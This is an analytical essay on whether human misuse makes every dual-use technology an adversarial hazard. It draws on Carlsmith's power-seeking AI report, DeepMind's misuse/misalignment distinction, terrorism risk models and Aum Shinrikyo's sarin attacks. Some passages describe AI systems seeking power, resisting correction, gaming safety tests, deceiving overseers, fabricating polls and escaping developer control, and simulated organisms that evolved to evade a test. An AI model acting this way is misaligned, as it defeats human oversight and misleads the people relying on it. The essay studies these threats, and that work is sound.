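# Whether human misuse makes every dual-use technology an adversarial hazard

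## The argument from an optimizing adversary and the objection that it covers every technology

A dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. The chemistry that yields pesticides also yields nerve agents, and a hijacker can use an airliner as a missile. One argument for fearing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is based on how adversaries behave. An adversary who looks for weak points, and looks again after each repair, may do something next year that nothing in the record foreshadows, so a long period without attacks offers little reassurance. Critics answer that people who attack with chemicals, germs, aircraft and computer networks behave the same way. They conclude that anyone who accepts the argument must either condemn all of those technologies along with AI or admit that the argument is not specific to AI.

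Both sides are talking about adversarial optimization, in which an agent whose aims conflict with the defender's searches for the action that best defeats the defence, and keeps searching as the defence changes. They disagree about which agent does the searching.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) contrasts power-seeking AI with plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, whose damage may be terrible but is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it doesn't try to spread or resist the people cleaning it up. An AI system that sought power might do both. Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any objective, because a system will usually get further if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. If its objectives clashed with people's, it would therefore have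 reason to work against anyone trying to stop it.

He means only AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. They must also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to predict the consequences of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but models only the game.

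In a footnote, Carlsmith softens the contrast. Pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (imagined microscopic machines that copy themselves without limit) are closer to the AI case than reactor debris is, because they are good at replicating, but they still lack the agency and intelligence he has in mind. An experiment he quotes elsewhere in the report suggests how far a replicator can get without either. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit the replication rate of some simulated organisms. His program paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating while they were in it. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks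 that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random, so some of them escaped deletion. Mutation and selection had defeated the defence twice without any organism planning it. The boundary between passive and active harm is therefore blurrier than the reactor example suggests, and biological hazards fall close to that boundary.

Opposition also differs from spread. Carlsmith thinks an engineered virus is a better analogue for a power-seeking AI than a plane or a rocket, because an escaped virus gets harder to contain as it spreads and leaves little room for learning from error. But a virus can spread this way without any plan to defeat anyone. Only a strategic agent can deliberately pass a safety test to look safer than it is, which planes and reactors never do. Computer security is the only discipline Carlsmith can name that routinely plans for an opponent's options.

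In a March 2022 talk about the report, Carlsmith said that we have "basically never faced" a technology that works against attempts to fix it. This is more or less right if the resistance has to come from the artefact itself, but plainly wrong if it can come from the people using it. As he says, a crashed plane just sits there, but a hijacked plane has someone at the controls who can resist. The critics' objection starts from cases like the hijacking.

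### A weak version and a strong one

For any technology T, the weak version of the argument runs as follows.

1. Some people want to do harm with T. They search for weak points and change their method when a defence closes one.
2. The record of past harm from T reflects the methods those people had found, against the defences of the time.
3. So past frequencies set no upper bound on future harm from T.
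4. A technology whose future harm has no such bound calls for exceptional restraint, however quiet its record.
5. So T calls for exceptional restraint.

Steps 1 to 3 are a warning about base rates. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. It predicts engine failures fairly well because worn bearings do not change their behaviour when mechanics start inspecting them, but attackers do change theirs in response to scrutiny. A past record is still evidence even though it sets no upper bound, and how much it reveals depends on the mathematics of attackers who choose when to attack.

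The strong version has different premises.

1. Some future forms of T will make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world that includes the people who could stop them.
2. Those objectives may conflict with people's, although nobody intended it.
3. Power helps with almost any objective, so such a system would have reason to gain power and to resist correction.
4. So T itself may become the attacker, with no human attacker involved.

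Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, reconstruct a closely related argument. In their version, people could build an AI system with a decisive advantage over every other form of intelligence, and might be unable to control it. Its abilities are logically independent of its goals, so great ability does not guarantee decent aims. AI systems are also likely to converge on certain intermediate goals that are bad for humans. The argument reaches the weak conclusion that people could possibly build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. Carlsmith makes a stronger claim with his own six-step argument, estimating about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls these estimates rough and subjective, and several of the steps behind them are in dispute, including whether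 a misaligned AI would be an adversary at all.

Vold and Harris call loss of control a risk "novel to AI as technology", whereas AI weapons and an AI arms race have much in common with older dangers such as nuclear weapons. This distinction is close to the one between the two versions.

### Whose intent is bad

The weak version concerns misuse, which is harm that a person intentionally uses a technology to cause. The strong version concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for handling AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work, separates the two by which actor has bad intent. The user is the adversary in misuse, as when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In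 misalignment the adversary is the AI, and the paper's example is a system that gives answers it knows are wrong but that hold up under its overseers' scrutiny.

Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because the remedies differ. A developer can counter a bad user by restricting access, watching for suspicious requests and stopping thieves from copying the model. If the model itself is misaligned, the developer has to improve the training and oversight, and then treat the system as an untrusted insider in case that fails. Shah and colleagues set aside harms that involve no adversary, such as when an AI burns out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

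Their definition of misalignment is broader than the strong version needs. They count a system as "knowing" about a harm whenever the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, so a loan-scoring model biased against a minority is misaligned, even though it harms people without searching for a way past anyone's defence. Their imagined city-planning system is closer to what the strong version needs. It is aware that most people would dislike its plan, and it gets the plan adopted by fabricating polls and hiding complaints. Their definition of misuse is narrower than the one above, because it requires the user to go against the developer's intent. It therefore excludes a group that makes its own nerve agent, although that group is misusing chemistry.

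Shah and colleagues stress that the categories also overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help smuggle it out of the company that built it.

### Proving too much

The premises of the weak version hold when T is chemistry, since people have wanted to poison others and have looked for ways to do it that the authorities had not foreseen. Biotechnology, aviation and the internet fit the premises just as well. Anyone who thinks the argument is sound for AI must therefore think it is sound for commercial flying, and accept that airlines should not operate on anything like their present terms, which almost nobody believes.

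An argument proves too much if, were it sound, it would also establish something known to be false. In Scott Alexander's example, from *Proving Too Much* (Slate Star Codex, 2013), a believer tells an atheist that he cannot deny God's existence because nobody can disprove it. By the same reasoning, the atheist could not deny that Bigfoot exists. One reader commented on the post that this kind of reply shows that an argument is flawed without identifying the flaw.

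In *On Proving Too Much*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi uses Anselm's proof of God to show where an argument can fail when the same reasoning also leads to a false conclusion. Anselm argued that God is by definition the greatest conceivable being and that existing is greater than not existing, so God exists. His critic Gaunilo used the same reasoning to conclude that a perfect island exists. Because that conclusion is false, the argument must have a false premise or be invalid. Mizrahi adds a milder reading for arguments that offer only partial support, where the parallel conclusion is implausible rather than false and the original reasons turn out to be inconclusive.

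The flaw in the weak version is step 4. Steps 1 to 3 apply to aviation about as well as to AI, and nothing absurd follows from them; airports screen passengers because hijackers adapt. Step 4 treats the past record as the only thing that could limit future harm, and it ignores benefits. Shah and colleagues make the point about benefits for AI by noting that safety is easy if it is the only goal, since a system that nobody builds harms nobody. With step 4, the argument would rule out chemistry as well as AI. The rest of the weak version is true, but it gives no reason to fear AI more than chemistry.

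A defender of the argument has three ways to reply, and one is to accept the conclusion for the other technologies. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay on a saying among philosophers, describes how the same valid argument can persuade one person of its conclusion and another that a premise is false. Somebody who worries about pandemics may see a good reason to fear biotechnology as well where the critic sees an absurdity. Carlsmith does something like this for one part of biotechnology when he writes that a virus with a significant chance of killing nearly everyone would need a storage facility that could withstand nuclear attack, and so nobody should ever create one. That seems right about the virus, but it would be a strange conclusion about crop breeding, let alone airliners, so a defender has to justify this reply separately for each technology.

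The defender can also point to a difference between AI and the other technologies, but the difference must be relevant to the argument. AI runs on computer chips and sarin does not, but that changes nothing in steps 1 to 5. A commenter on Alexander's post offered a test case in which one person argues that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves, and another objects that marriage would then be wrong too, because domestic violence exists. Another commenter answered that a wife can leave a violent husband, while a slave cannot leave a violent master. The answer works, but it replaces the original argument with one that depends on the slave's captivity as well as the beatings. Similarly, a defender who replies that an AI, unlike a nerve agent, might choose its own targets has replaced the weak version of the argument with the strong one. The new premises are about machines, so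 the long history of human attackers cannot establish them.

Or the defender can deny that the other technologies fit premise 1, because actual attackers may search lazily, want limited things or fear prison. Shah and colleagues judge that social norms, law, police and intelligence services are fairly effective at preventing deliberate severe harm, partly by making attacks impossible and partly by making them unappealing. If so, chemistry may have seen little misuse because few people are both able and willing to attack, and optimizing human adversaries are rarer than the objection implies. But the same shortage of attackers would also limit the misuse of AI, unless AI itself made up for it. Whether it does has to be learned from cases, but Shah and colleagues fear that it could, by giving a single user weapons expertise and the equivalent of a large workforce, and by helping attackers escape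 detection.

### Four questions for each case

The history of attacks can help to decide among these replies if one asks the same things about each attack.

1. Who chose the goal, and who did the searching? In most attacks the same people do both. With AI the two jobs can come apart. A person may pick the victim and leave the search for a way in to a machine, which is still misuse. The strong version needs a case in which no person chose the harm.

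2. What limited the harm? The attackers may have lacked skill, materials or the wish to do worse, or a defence may have held, or they may have been unlucky. Some of these limits would also apply to a capable AI system and others would not. Prison, for one, deters people.

3. How did attackers and defenders adapt? Premise 1 of the weak version predicts that attackers will switch to another target or method when a defence goes up. If they mostly gave up, or repeated themselves until somebody caught them, the premise is weaker for that technology than the critics suppose.

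4. How does the worst attack compare with the worst accident? If an intelligent opponent makes a technology far more dangerous than chance does, the worst attack should be much the larger of the two. For AI this comparison needs some care. Vold and Harris discuss loss of control under accidents, as a system behaving in ways nobody intended, while Shah and colleagues treat the same system as an adversary.

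## How a threat that chooses differs from one that strikes at random

Engineers use event trees to estimate how likely a reactor is to melt down, because there have been too few meltdowns to calculate the probability from past cases. An event tree is a diagram that starts from a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a pump or valve might fail. Engineers assign a probability to each branch, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add the results for the paths that end in a meltdown. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, suits reactors because parts such as pumps and bearings do not behave differently in response to being studied.

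After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security adopted the method for terrorism, along with a formula that condenses it:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does. If an attack has a 10% chance of occurring and a 50% chance of succeeding, and would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded, multiplying the three gives 50 expected deaths. A department can repeat the calculation for every port and pathogen and spend its money where the result is largest.

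Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the formula goes wrong when an attacker can do research. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, so he carries out the third. The attacks that the experts thought most likely now have no chance of happening. An attacker less confident in his own judgement might instead attempt whatever the experts rate most likely to succeed. In that case any ranking would come true, even one produced by a random number generator.

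Secrecy does not fix the vulnerability term, because the chance that an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's patience, which the formula omits. Suppose the odds of success vary from day to day and a patient attacker waits until they reach 90%. His attacks will succeed at least nine times in ten, however poor the odds are on an average day. An attacker who accepts 40% will strike sooner and fail more often.

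### An attacker who can check first

In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker has two plans, A and B, but can carry out only one. Both sides agree at the start that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. Without any protection, a successful attack kills 1 million people. The defender can afford either heavy protection against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or light protection against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Protective measures such as early warning and damage control limit the deaths without changing whether the attack succeeds. The attacker cares only about success and always chooses the plan with the better odds.

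A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so it assigns a threat of 1 to B and 0 to A and recommends guarding B. This is good advice if he can learn nothing more before he strikes, because guarding B is expected to save 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while light protection for both is expected to save 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000).

Now suppose he can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 0.6 chance that the answer is yes, and then he uses B. There is a 0.4 chance that the answer is no, and then he falls back on A, which he cannot check and which still works with probability 0.3. The expected lives saved are:

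- guarding B alone: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- splitting the defence: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000

Splitting is now better by 36,000 lives, although neither plan has become easier or deadlier. The attacker's research has raised his overall chance of success from 0.6 to 0.72, and all of the increase comes from plan A, which the conventional analysis had ruled out.

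Research matters here only if it can change the attacker's choice. Brown and Cox also consider a weaker investigation that would move B's chance of success to either 0.8 or 0.4, and A's to either 0.25 or 0.35. B remains more likely to succeed whatever he learns, so he attacks with B and the defender should guard B. In a third case, he can find out for certain whether each plan would work, and he picks A if both would. He then uses A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and otherwise doesn't attack.

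The expected deaths under each defence follow from these figures.

| Defence | Attacker learns nothing that changes his choice | Attacker can check B | Attacker can check A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know what the attacker can find out cannot tell which column applies. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. Here that is light protection, with a worst expected loss of 144,000 deaths, compared with 342,000 for guarding B. However, if the attacker turns out to know nothing useful, light protection leads to 60,000 more deaths than guarding B.

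Brown and Cox also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can check both plans, since he will sometimes discover that neither works and give up. This is true of the number of attacks but not of deaths, because an attacker who checks both plans succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 60% for one who checks neither. Without any protection, his better information raises expected deaths by 120,000.

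The example also makes the defender's task easier, because this attacker doesn't care how many people he kills and never reacts to the protection. The result changes if he sees the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible. When B has heavy protection, B kills only 100,000 people even if it is certain to work, while attempting A kills 300,000 on average, so he always chooses A. Heavy protection for B therefore leaves 300,000 expected deaths, compared with 144,000 under light protection. This switch is called substitution, and people usually look for it in the history of airport screening.

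### What past attacks leave out

Counting past attacks to avoid guesswork about the attacker can mislead an analyst. Brown and Cox illustrate this with an invented record in which attack type A has succeeded in 505 of 1,100 attempts (46%) and type B in only 110 of 1,011 (11%). The obvious policy is to strengthen the defences against A.

But the defender's table combines two grades of attacker, elite and ordinary. Elite attackers succeeded in 500 of 1,000 attempts with A and in 10 of 11 with B. Ordinary attackers succeeded in 5 of 100 with A and in 100 of 1,000 with B. B works about twice as often as A for both grades. A looked more dangerous only because the elite attackers had mostly used it. If better defences against A push everyone towards B, each grade's success rate will roughly double.

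This reversal is Simpson's paradox, which can arise without an adversary, for instance when a hospital takes the sickest patients and so has the most deaths. An adversary adds the danger that the defender's response will change who uses which method. The invented example is a good warning about the record, but it depends on attackers leaving a better option mostly unused. The elite ones used A a thousand times although B had worked for them in 10 of 11 attempts, which makes sense only if B cost more, did less damage or was not yet known to work so well.

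### Whether probabilities are still useful

Brown and Cox were answering Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), who call terrorists' ability to adapt a major challenge for risk analysis in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They discuss game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on each other, as one of the tools for meeting that challenge, but still defend expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argue that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, whether it concerns a valve or a terrorist, so they see no fundamental difference between the two cases. Earlier in the dispute, in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009) pointed out that probabilistic risk analysis had been used for more than 30 years in industrial safety, environmental protection and medicine, but conceded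 that its application to terrorism was new and controversial.

In the example of plans A and B, Brown and Cox themselves assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the two attacks, so the example does not refute the use of such probabilities. These are the defender's probabilities, given what he knows about the attacker's research. The conventional analysis went wrong by assuming that the attacker would know no more than the defender when he chose. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what the attacker might learn, but complain that analysts skip this step and ask experts for a number instead.

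The ranking of five attacks is a harder case for Ezell and colleagues. If an attacker sees the experts' ranking and always avoids the attack at the top, the ranking will be wrong however much the experts know. Game theory can handle this by looking for a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by abandoning. But the result depends on what the attacker wants, which the defender may also have to guess. Probabilities are therefore still usable against an attacker who chooses, but they have to come from a model of how he chooses, and they can go out of date as soon as he learns about them.

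A committee of the US National Research Council had already criticised the department's practice in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (National Academies Press, 2008). The department's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism used an event tree whose stages ran from how often a group would start an attack to whether it would attack repeatedly. Some events in the tree were decisions by terrorists, but the model treated them as random, with probabilities that did not depend on how much harm each choice would do. If a pathogen had become ten times deadlier, the model would have left the probability of its use unchanged. The committee advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

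The committee also proposed replacements. One replaces each chance event that represents a terrorist's decision with a choice of whichever option has the highest expected damage. In another, the defender invests in protection that is too large to hide, the attacker observes it and chooses the most damaging attack that remains, and the defender then limits the damage with what it bought. For example, the government might buy 100 million doses of one anthrax vaccine or the same number of another. After an anthrax attack, it could distribute only the vaccine it had bought. The committee also suggested red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win, although this exposes weaknesses without showing which ones deserve funding.

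The three-step model assumes that the attacker wants exactly what the defender fears. The committee thought that al-Qaeda's captured training manual supported this assumption, and noted that the defender does better than the model predicts if the attacker wants something else. That is reassuring about deaths but less so about cost, because money spent on a worst case that nobody intends can't be spent on likelier ones. Because these models assume an attacker who searches thoroughly, they can't help settle whether real attackers do. The two criticisms are also not independent, since Gerald Brown was one of the three researchers who adapted the three-step model for the committee.

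### How much worse search makes the worst case

An attacker who chooses can also compare many possible attacks and pick the most harmful. How much the attacker gains from this depends on how harm varies among those attacks.

Some quantities, such as adult height, stay close to their average, and doubling the number of people measured barely raises the height of the tallest. Others have a heavy tail, which means that very large values are rare but far more frequent than they would be under a bell curve or an exponential curve. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, illustrate the difference by imagining that Americans' heights followed a heavy-tailed curve called a power law, with roughly the same average as now. That average would describe hardly anybody, because about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, some 10,000 would be as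 tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

A made-up calculation, with no data behind it, shows what this does to search. Suppose an attacker has n independent options and takes the most harmful. If F(x) is the chance that a single option does less harm than x, the chance that all n do less is F(x) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that equal to one half gives the median harm of the worst option. Take two possible curves:

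- Harms follow an exponential curve with mean 1, so the chance that an option exceeds x is e^(−x). The median worst harm is about ln(n / ln 2), which is 5 for 100 options and 9.6 for 10,000.
- Harms follow a Pareto law, the standard power law, with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 2, so the chance that an option exceeds x is 1/x². The median worst harm is about √(n / ln 2), which is 12 for 100 options and 120 for 10,000.

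Searching a hundred times as much less than doubles the harm on the exponential curve but multiplies it by ten on the Pareto curve. Search therefore leads to extreme harm mainly when the harm from the available options already has a heavy tail. If a technology's worst possible use is only a few times worse than its typical use, even clever study will not make it catastrophic.

The attacker also has to recognise the best option and be able to carry it out. If he can't tell the options apart and picks at random, the median harm is 0.7 on the exponential curve and 1.4 on the Pareto curve, however long his list. If only one option in ten is within his means, and feasibility is unrelated to harm, a list of 10,000 options is equivalent to 1,000 feasible ones, and the median harm on the Pareto curve drops from 120 to 38. In practice the deadliest plans are often the hardest to carry out, and then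 the harm he can do drops further.

Accidents can reach the same extremes without any search. Among 10,000 accidents with harms drawn from the same Pareto curve, the worst harm will also typically be about 120. But society has to go through all 10,000 to get there, while a perfect searcher can inflict that harm with his first attack. Search makes the extreme arrive sooner and recur more often. A long quiet record is less reassuring against such a searcher, because he doesn't have to cause smaller harms first.

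### The record of deadly attacks

The death tolls of terrorist attacks have a heavy tail. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 to test whether an attack as large as that of 11 September was an outlier. They set the threshold at 2,749 deaths, the number in their data for New York. Before fitting any curve, they removed the New York attack, which left the August 2007 truck bombing at Sinjar, Iraq, with about 500 deaths, as the largest.

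They found that a power law with an exponent of 2.4 fits attacks with at least ten deaths well. This exponent describes how the frequency of attacks with exactly x deaths declines as x grows. The share of attacks with at least x deaths declines more slowly, with an exponent of 1.4, which is the figure to compare with the 2 in the made-up calculation. An attack that kills at least 200 people is therefore only about 2.6 times rarer than one that kills at least 100.

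In a rough version of their estimate, the chance that an attack with at least ten deaths reaches 2,749 is (2,749 / 10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. There were 994 attacks with at least ten deaths in the forty years, so the expected number on the scale of 11 September is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is about 32%.

Their full method also allows for uncertainty in the curve. They drew 10,000 random resamples of the data, fitted a curve to each and averaged the results. They also tried two other curves, because they could not tell from the data which was right. The power law put the probability of an attack of this size at 30%, or 35% if the starting point of the tail could vary, a stretched exponential gave 19%, and a log-normal gave 11%. Their headline range of 11–35% covers only these central estimates, and the 90% interval for the highest of them runs from 18% to 67%. A second database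 with a broader definition of terrorism gave 53%. An attack of this size was therefore not a statistical outlier, although its exact probability remains very uncertain.

The distribution of casualties has a heavier tail for some weapons than for others, meaning that a larger share of attacks are very large. A lower exponent indicates a heavier tail. In the earlier paper, Clauset and colleagues counted deaths and injuries together and found exponents of 2.5 for explosives, 2.4 for firearms, and 2.2 for a category of unconventional and unknown weapons that included the hijacked airliners. Chemical and biological weapons had the lowest exponent, at 1.5, but that figure rests on 19 attacks, and the casualty count for the largest, a sarin attack in Tokyo, is too high. Explosives were still more likely to cause a catastrophe, because terrorists so rarely used chemical or biological weapons. Clauset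 and Woodard estimated a 37% chance that an attack with explosives would have killed 2,749 or more people in the forty years, compared with 2.3% for a chemical or biological attack.

### A forecast and its result

Clauset and Woodard also made a forecast for 2012–2021, which depends heavily on how many deadly attacks occur.

| Deadly attacks a year | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
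|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 (status quo) | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

No single attack in those ten years killed 2,749 people. The deadliest was probably the Islamic State's massacre of captured cadets at Camp Speicher in Iraq in June 2014, which killed around 1,700 by the higher estimates. The group's killings of Yazidis that August may have taken more lives in total, but they went on for days across many villages, and the database behind the forecast has a separate record for each target, city and day.

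This outcome is weak evidence about the forecast. Assuming the status quo, a decade without such an attack was more likely than not under all three curves, with chances of 81%, 69% and 54%. The quiet decade favours the log-normal over the power law by only 1.5 to 1. It would be stronger evidence if there were well over 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as there probably were at the height of the wars in Iraq and Syria. At 10,000 a year, the chance of such a quiet decade under the power law was only 6%.

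Critics questioned the forecast's assumptions more than its arithmetic. The method treats attacks as independent and identically distributed, meaning that no attack affects another and the probabilities stay the same over time. In an *Editorial* (2013) introducing the paper, Paddock reported that the discussants questioned this assumption and how best to model rare events. One published comment, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), identifies a problem with predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard grant that the assumption would be foolish for a particular conflict or over a very long period. They think it holds well enough for the whole world over decades, and get a similar estimate from the attacks before 1998 and from the full record.

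That stability is evidence that base rates keep some value even when attackers adapt. The power-law pattern persisted over those forty years while terrorist groups came and went, suicide bombing spread, and governments changed their defences. Clauset and colleagues found that the average interval between severe attacks was 6.9 days in 1977–1997 and 5.3 days in 1998–2006, a small change given how widely the intervals varied. Attackers can adapt at every airport and embassy while the worldwide total stays fairly regular, just as a country's birth rate does although no one can predict a particular birth. A global base rate is therefore of some use to an insurer but very little use to someone guarding a particular building, and it has no bearing on an attacker unlike any in the record.

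The model contains no strategic attacker. Its only input is a list of death tolls, so it leaves out who carried out each attack, what they wanted and how anyone tried to stop them, except that past prevention has already affected which attacks entered the data. One could apply the same method to natural disasters, and Clauset and colleagues note that earthquakes, floods and forest fires follow power laws too. Since natural disasters don't choose their targets, a heavy tail does not prove optimization.

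We can't detect optimization from the slope of the tail either. In the made-up calculation, a randomly chosen option has a 1/x² chance of exceeding harm x. If the attacker picks the most harmful of n options, the chance becomes about n/x² once x is large enough. Large attacks are then about n times as frequent, but their frequency declines with size at the same rate. Attackers who searched carefully through mildly harmful options could therefore produce much the same table of death tolls as attackers who picked carelessly among very harmful ones. To tell them apart, we would have to know what the attackers considered, what they tried first and why they stopped looking.

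## Chemistry: the sarin attacks by Aum Shinrikyo

Analysts know an unusual amount about what Aum Shinrikyo tried and why it failed. This Japanese religious sect released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Several of its leaders later described how they had come to carry out the attacks. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) drew on interviews with them between 2008 and 2012 for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Some of the leaders were on death row at the time, and Japan executed 13 members of the sect in 2018.

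### The sect and its two attacks

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind practitioner of acupuncture and massage, founded Aum Shinrikyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995, up from about 4,000 in 1989. It controlled some two dozen properties there. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), the sect started work in Russia in 1991, and the Russian branch soon became its largest. Aum was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, although most were young and inexperienced. It spent millions of dollars on weapons.

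Asahara had predicted an apocalypse since 1985. At first he taught that his followers could avert it, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. Bleek traces the last change to the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By then its members had murdered a follower who wanted to leave, a lawyer who represented members' families, and the lawyer's wife and one-year-old son.

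The sect's attempts to use biological agents harmed nobody, and it came to rely on chemicals instead. On 27 June 1994, members released sarin from a truck in a residential part of Matsumoto. Olson (1999) explains in *Aum Shinrikyo* that three judges hearing a lawsuit involving the sect lived in a dormitory there. The judges survived, but the gas killed eight other people and injured about 660. One of the eight, a woman, died in 2008 after 14 years in a coma. The police had at first suspected her husband, who reported the attack.

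Nine months later, on the morning of 20 March 1995, five members released sarin on subway trains heading for Kasumigaseki, which serves Tokyo's government offices. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* gives the police count of 13 deaths and 6,226 reports of injury. A fourteenth victim died in 2020. Most injuries were fairly light. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, uses an earlier count of 12 deaths and lists 54 people with severe injuries, 980 with moderate ones and over 5,000 who sought medical help.

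In the attacks covered by *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020*, terrorists used explosives 18 times as often as chemicals, but the three attacks with the most casualties were all chemical. The Tokyo attack accounts for about three-fifths of the 9,061 injuries but only about 1% of the 1,123 deaths.

### Why so few people died

Aum had planned to kill far more people. It built a plant to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, and *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, a paper from the 1990s, reports that the sect acquired a Russian military helicopter and two drones for attacks on major Japanese cities. But the plant had stopped production by the autumn of 1994, and the sect failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers to restart it.

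That failure illustrates a problem Danzig and colleagues emphasise, which is that the leaders kept the weapons programme secret by doing the key work themselves, and so cut themselves off from people who knew more. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the crimes, including the attacks. Written instructions could not replace outside help, because much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning it is learned by practice. Danzig and colleagues found that the sect had to learn by trial and error, and that many of its chemical attacks and all of its biological ones failed. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig said at the study's launch that chemistry was still the easier route, because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a feel for the work. Some researchers fear that AI will make up for such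 missing skill.

Rank counted for more than expertise inside the sect. Asahara demanded quick results, and the rush caused accidents. His lieutenants exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please him, and he directed the work from their reports. This matters for adversarial optimization because a search can't improve if nobody tells the person directing it which attempts have failed.

Having many options did Aum little good, because the sect was also bad at telling promising weapons from fantasies. Its members took an interest in plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, and several went to Serbia to look through the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for earthquake machines. The sect bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium for a nuclear bomb.

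Even so, Aum did adapt, moving from biological agents to chemicals when the biological ones failed, and it carried on after failures that would have discouraged most people. Al-Qaeda, by contrast, gave up on such weapons in favour of methods it knew would work. Both groups substituted one weapon for another, but Aum did so within a much narrower range, since it kept looking for an exotic weapon when ordinary explosives were available.

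Spreading the sarin effectively was also hard, and Aum rushed the Tokyo attack because its leaders expected a police raid and wanted to disrupt it. Danzig and colleagues conclude that a properly prepared attack would have done far more harm. They also think more people would have died if Aum had not destroyed its purer sarin a few months earlier, for fear that the police would find it.

On 1 January 1995, a Japanese newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin near the sect's main compound. The investigation was slow, but it made the sect destroy its best weapon. In 1990, too, police had arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. CNAS's account of the launch describes the police effort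 as "remarkably lax" but says that their occasional actions badly disrupted the programme. Fear of the police therefore did a lot to protect the public, although it also set off the worst attack, in March 1995.

### An accident and attacks by governments

The Bhopal disaster of December 1984 killed far more people than Aum's two attacks combined. A Union Carbide pesticide plant in the Indian city leaked methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas. *Mass Casualties and Health Care Following the Release of Toxic Chemicals* puts the toll at as many as 5,000 dead and more than 14,000 injured. Other estimates, which count people who died years later, put the deaths at 15,000 or more. Union Carbide has long claimed that a disgruntled worker caused the leak, while Indian investigators blamed the plant's design and upkeep. Even by the company's account, the worker meant to spoil a batch of chemicals, not to poison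 a city.

| Event | Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, 1984 | Industrial accident | About 5,000; some estimates are three times as high |
| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Attack by the Iraqi government | About 3,200 to 5,000 |
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Attack by Aum | 8 |
| Tokyo, 1995 | Attack by Aum | 14 |
| Ghouta, Syria, 2013 | Attack attributed to the Syrian government | From several hundred to about 1,400 |

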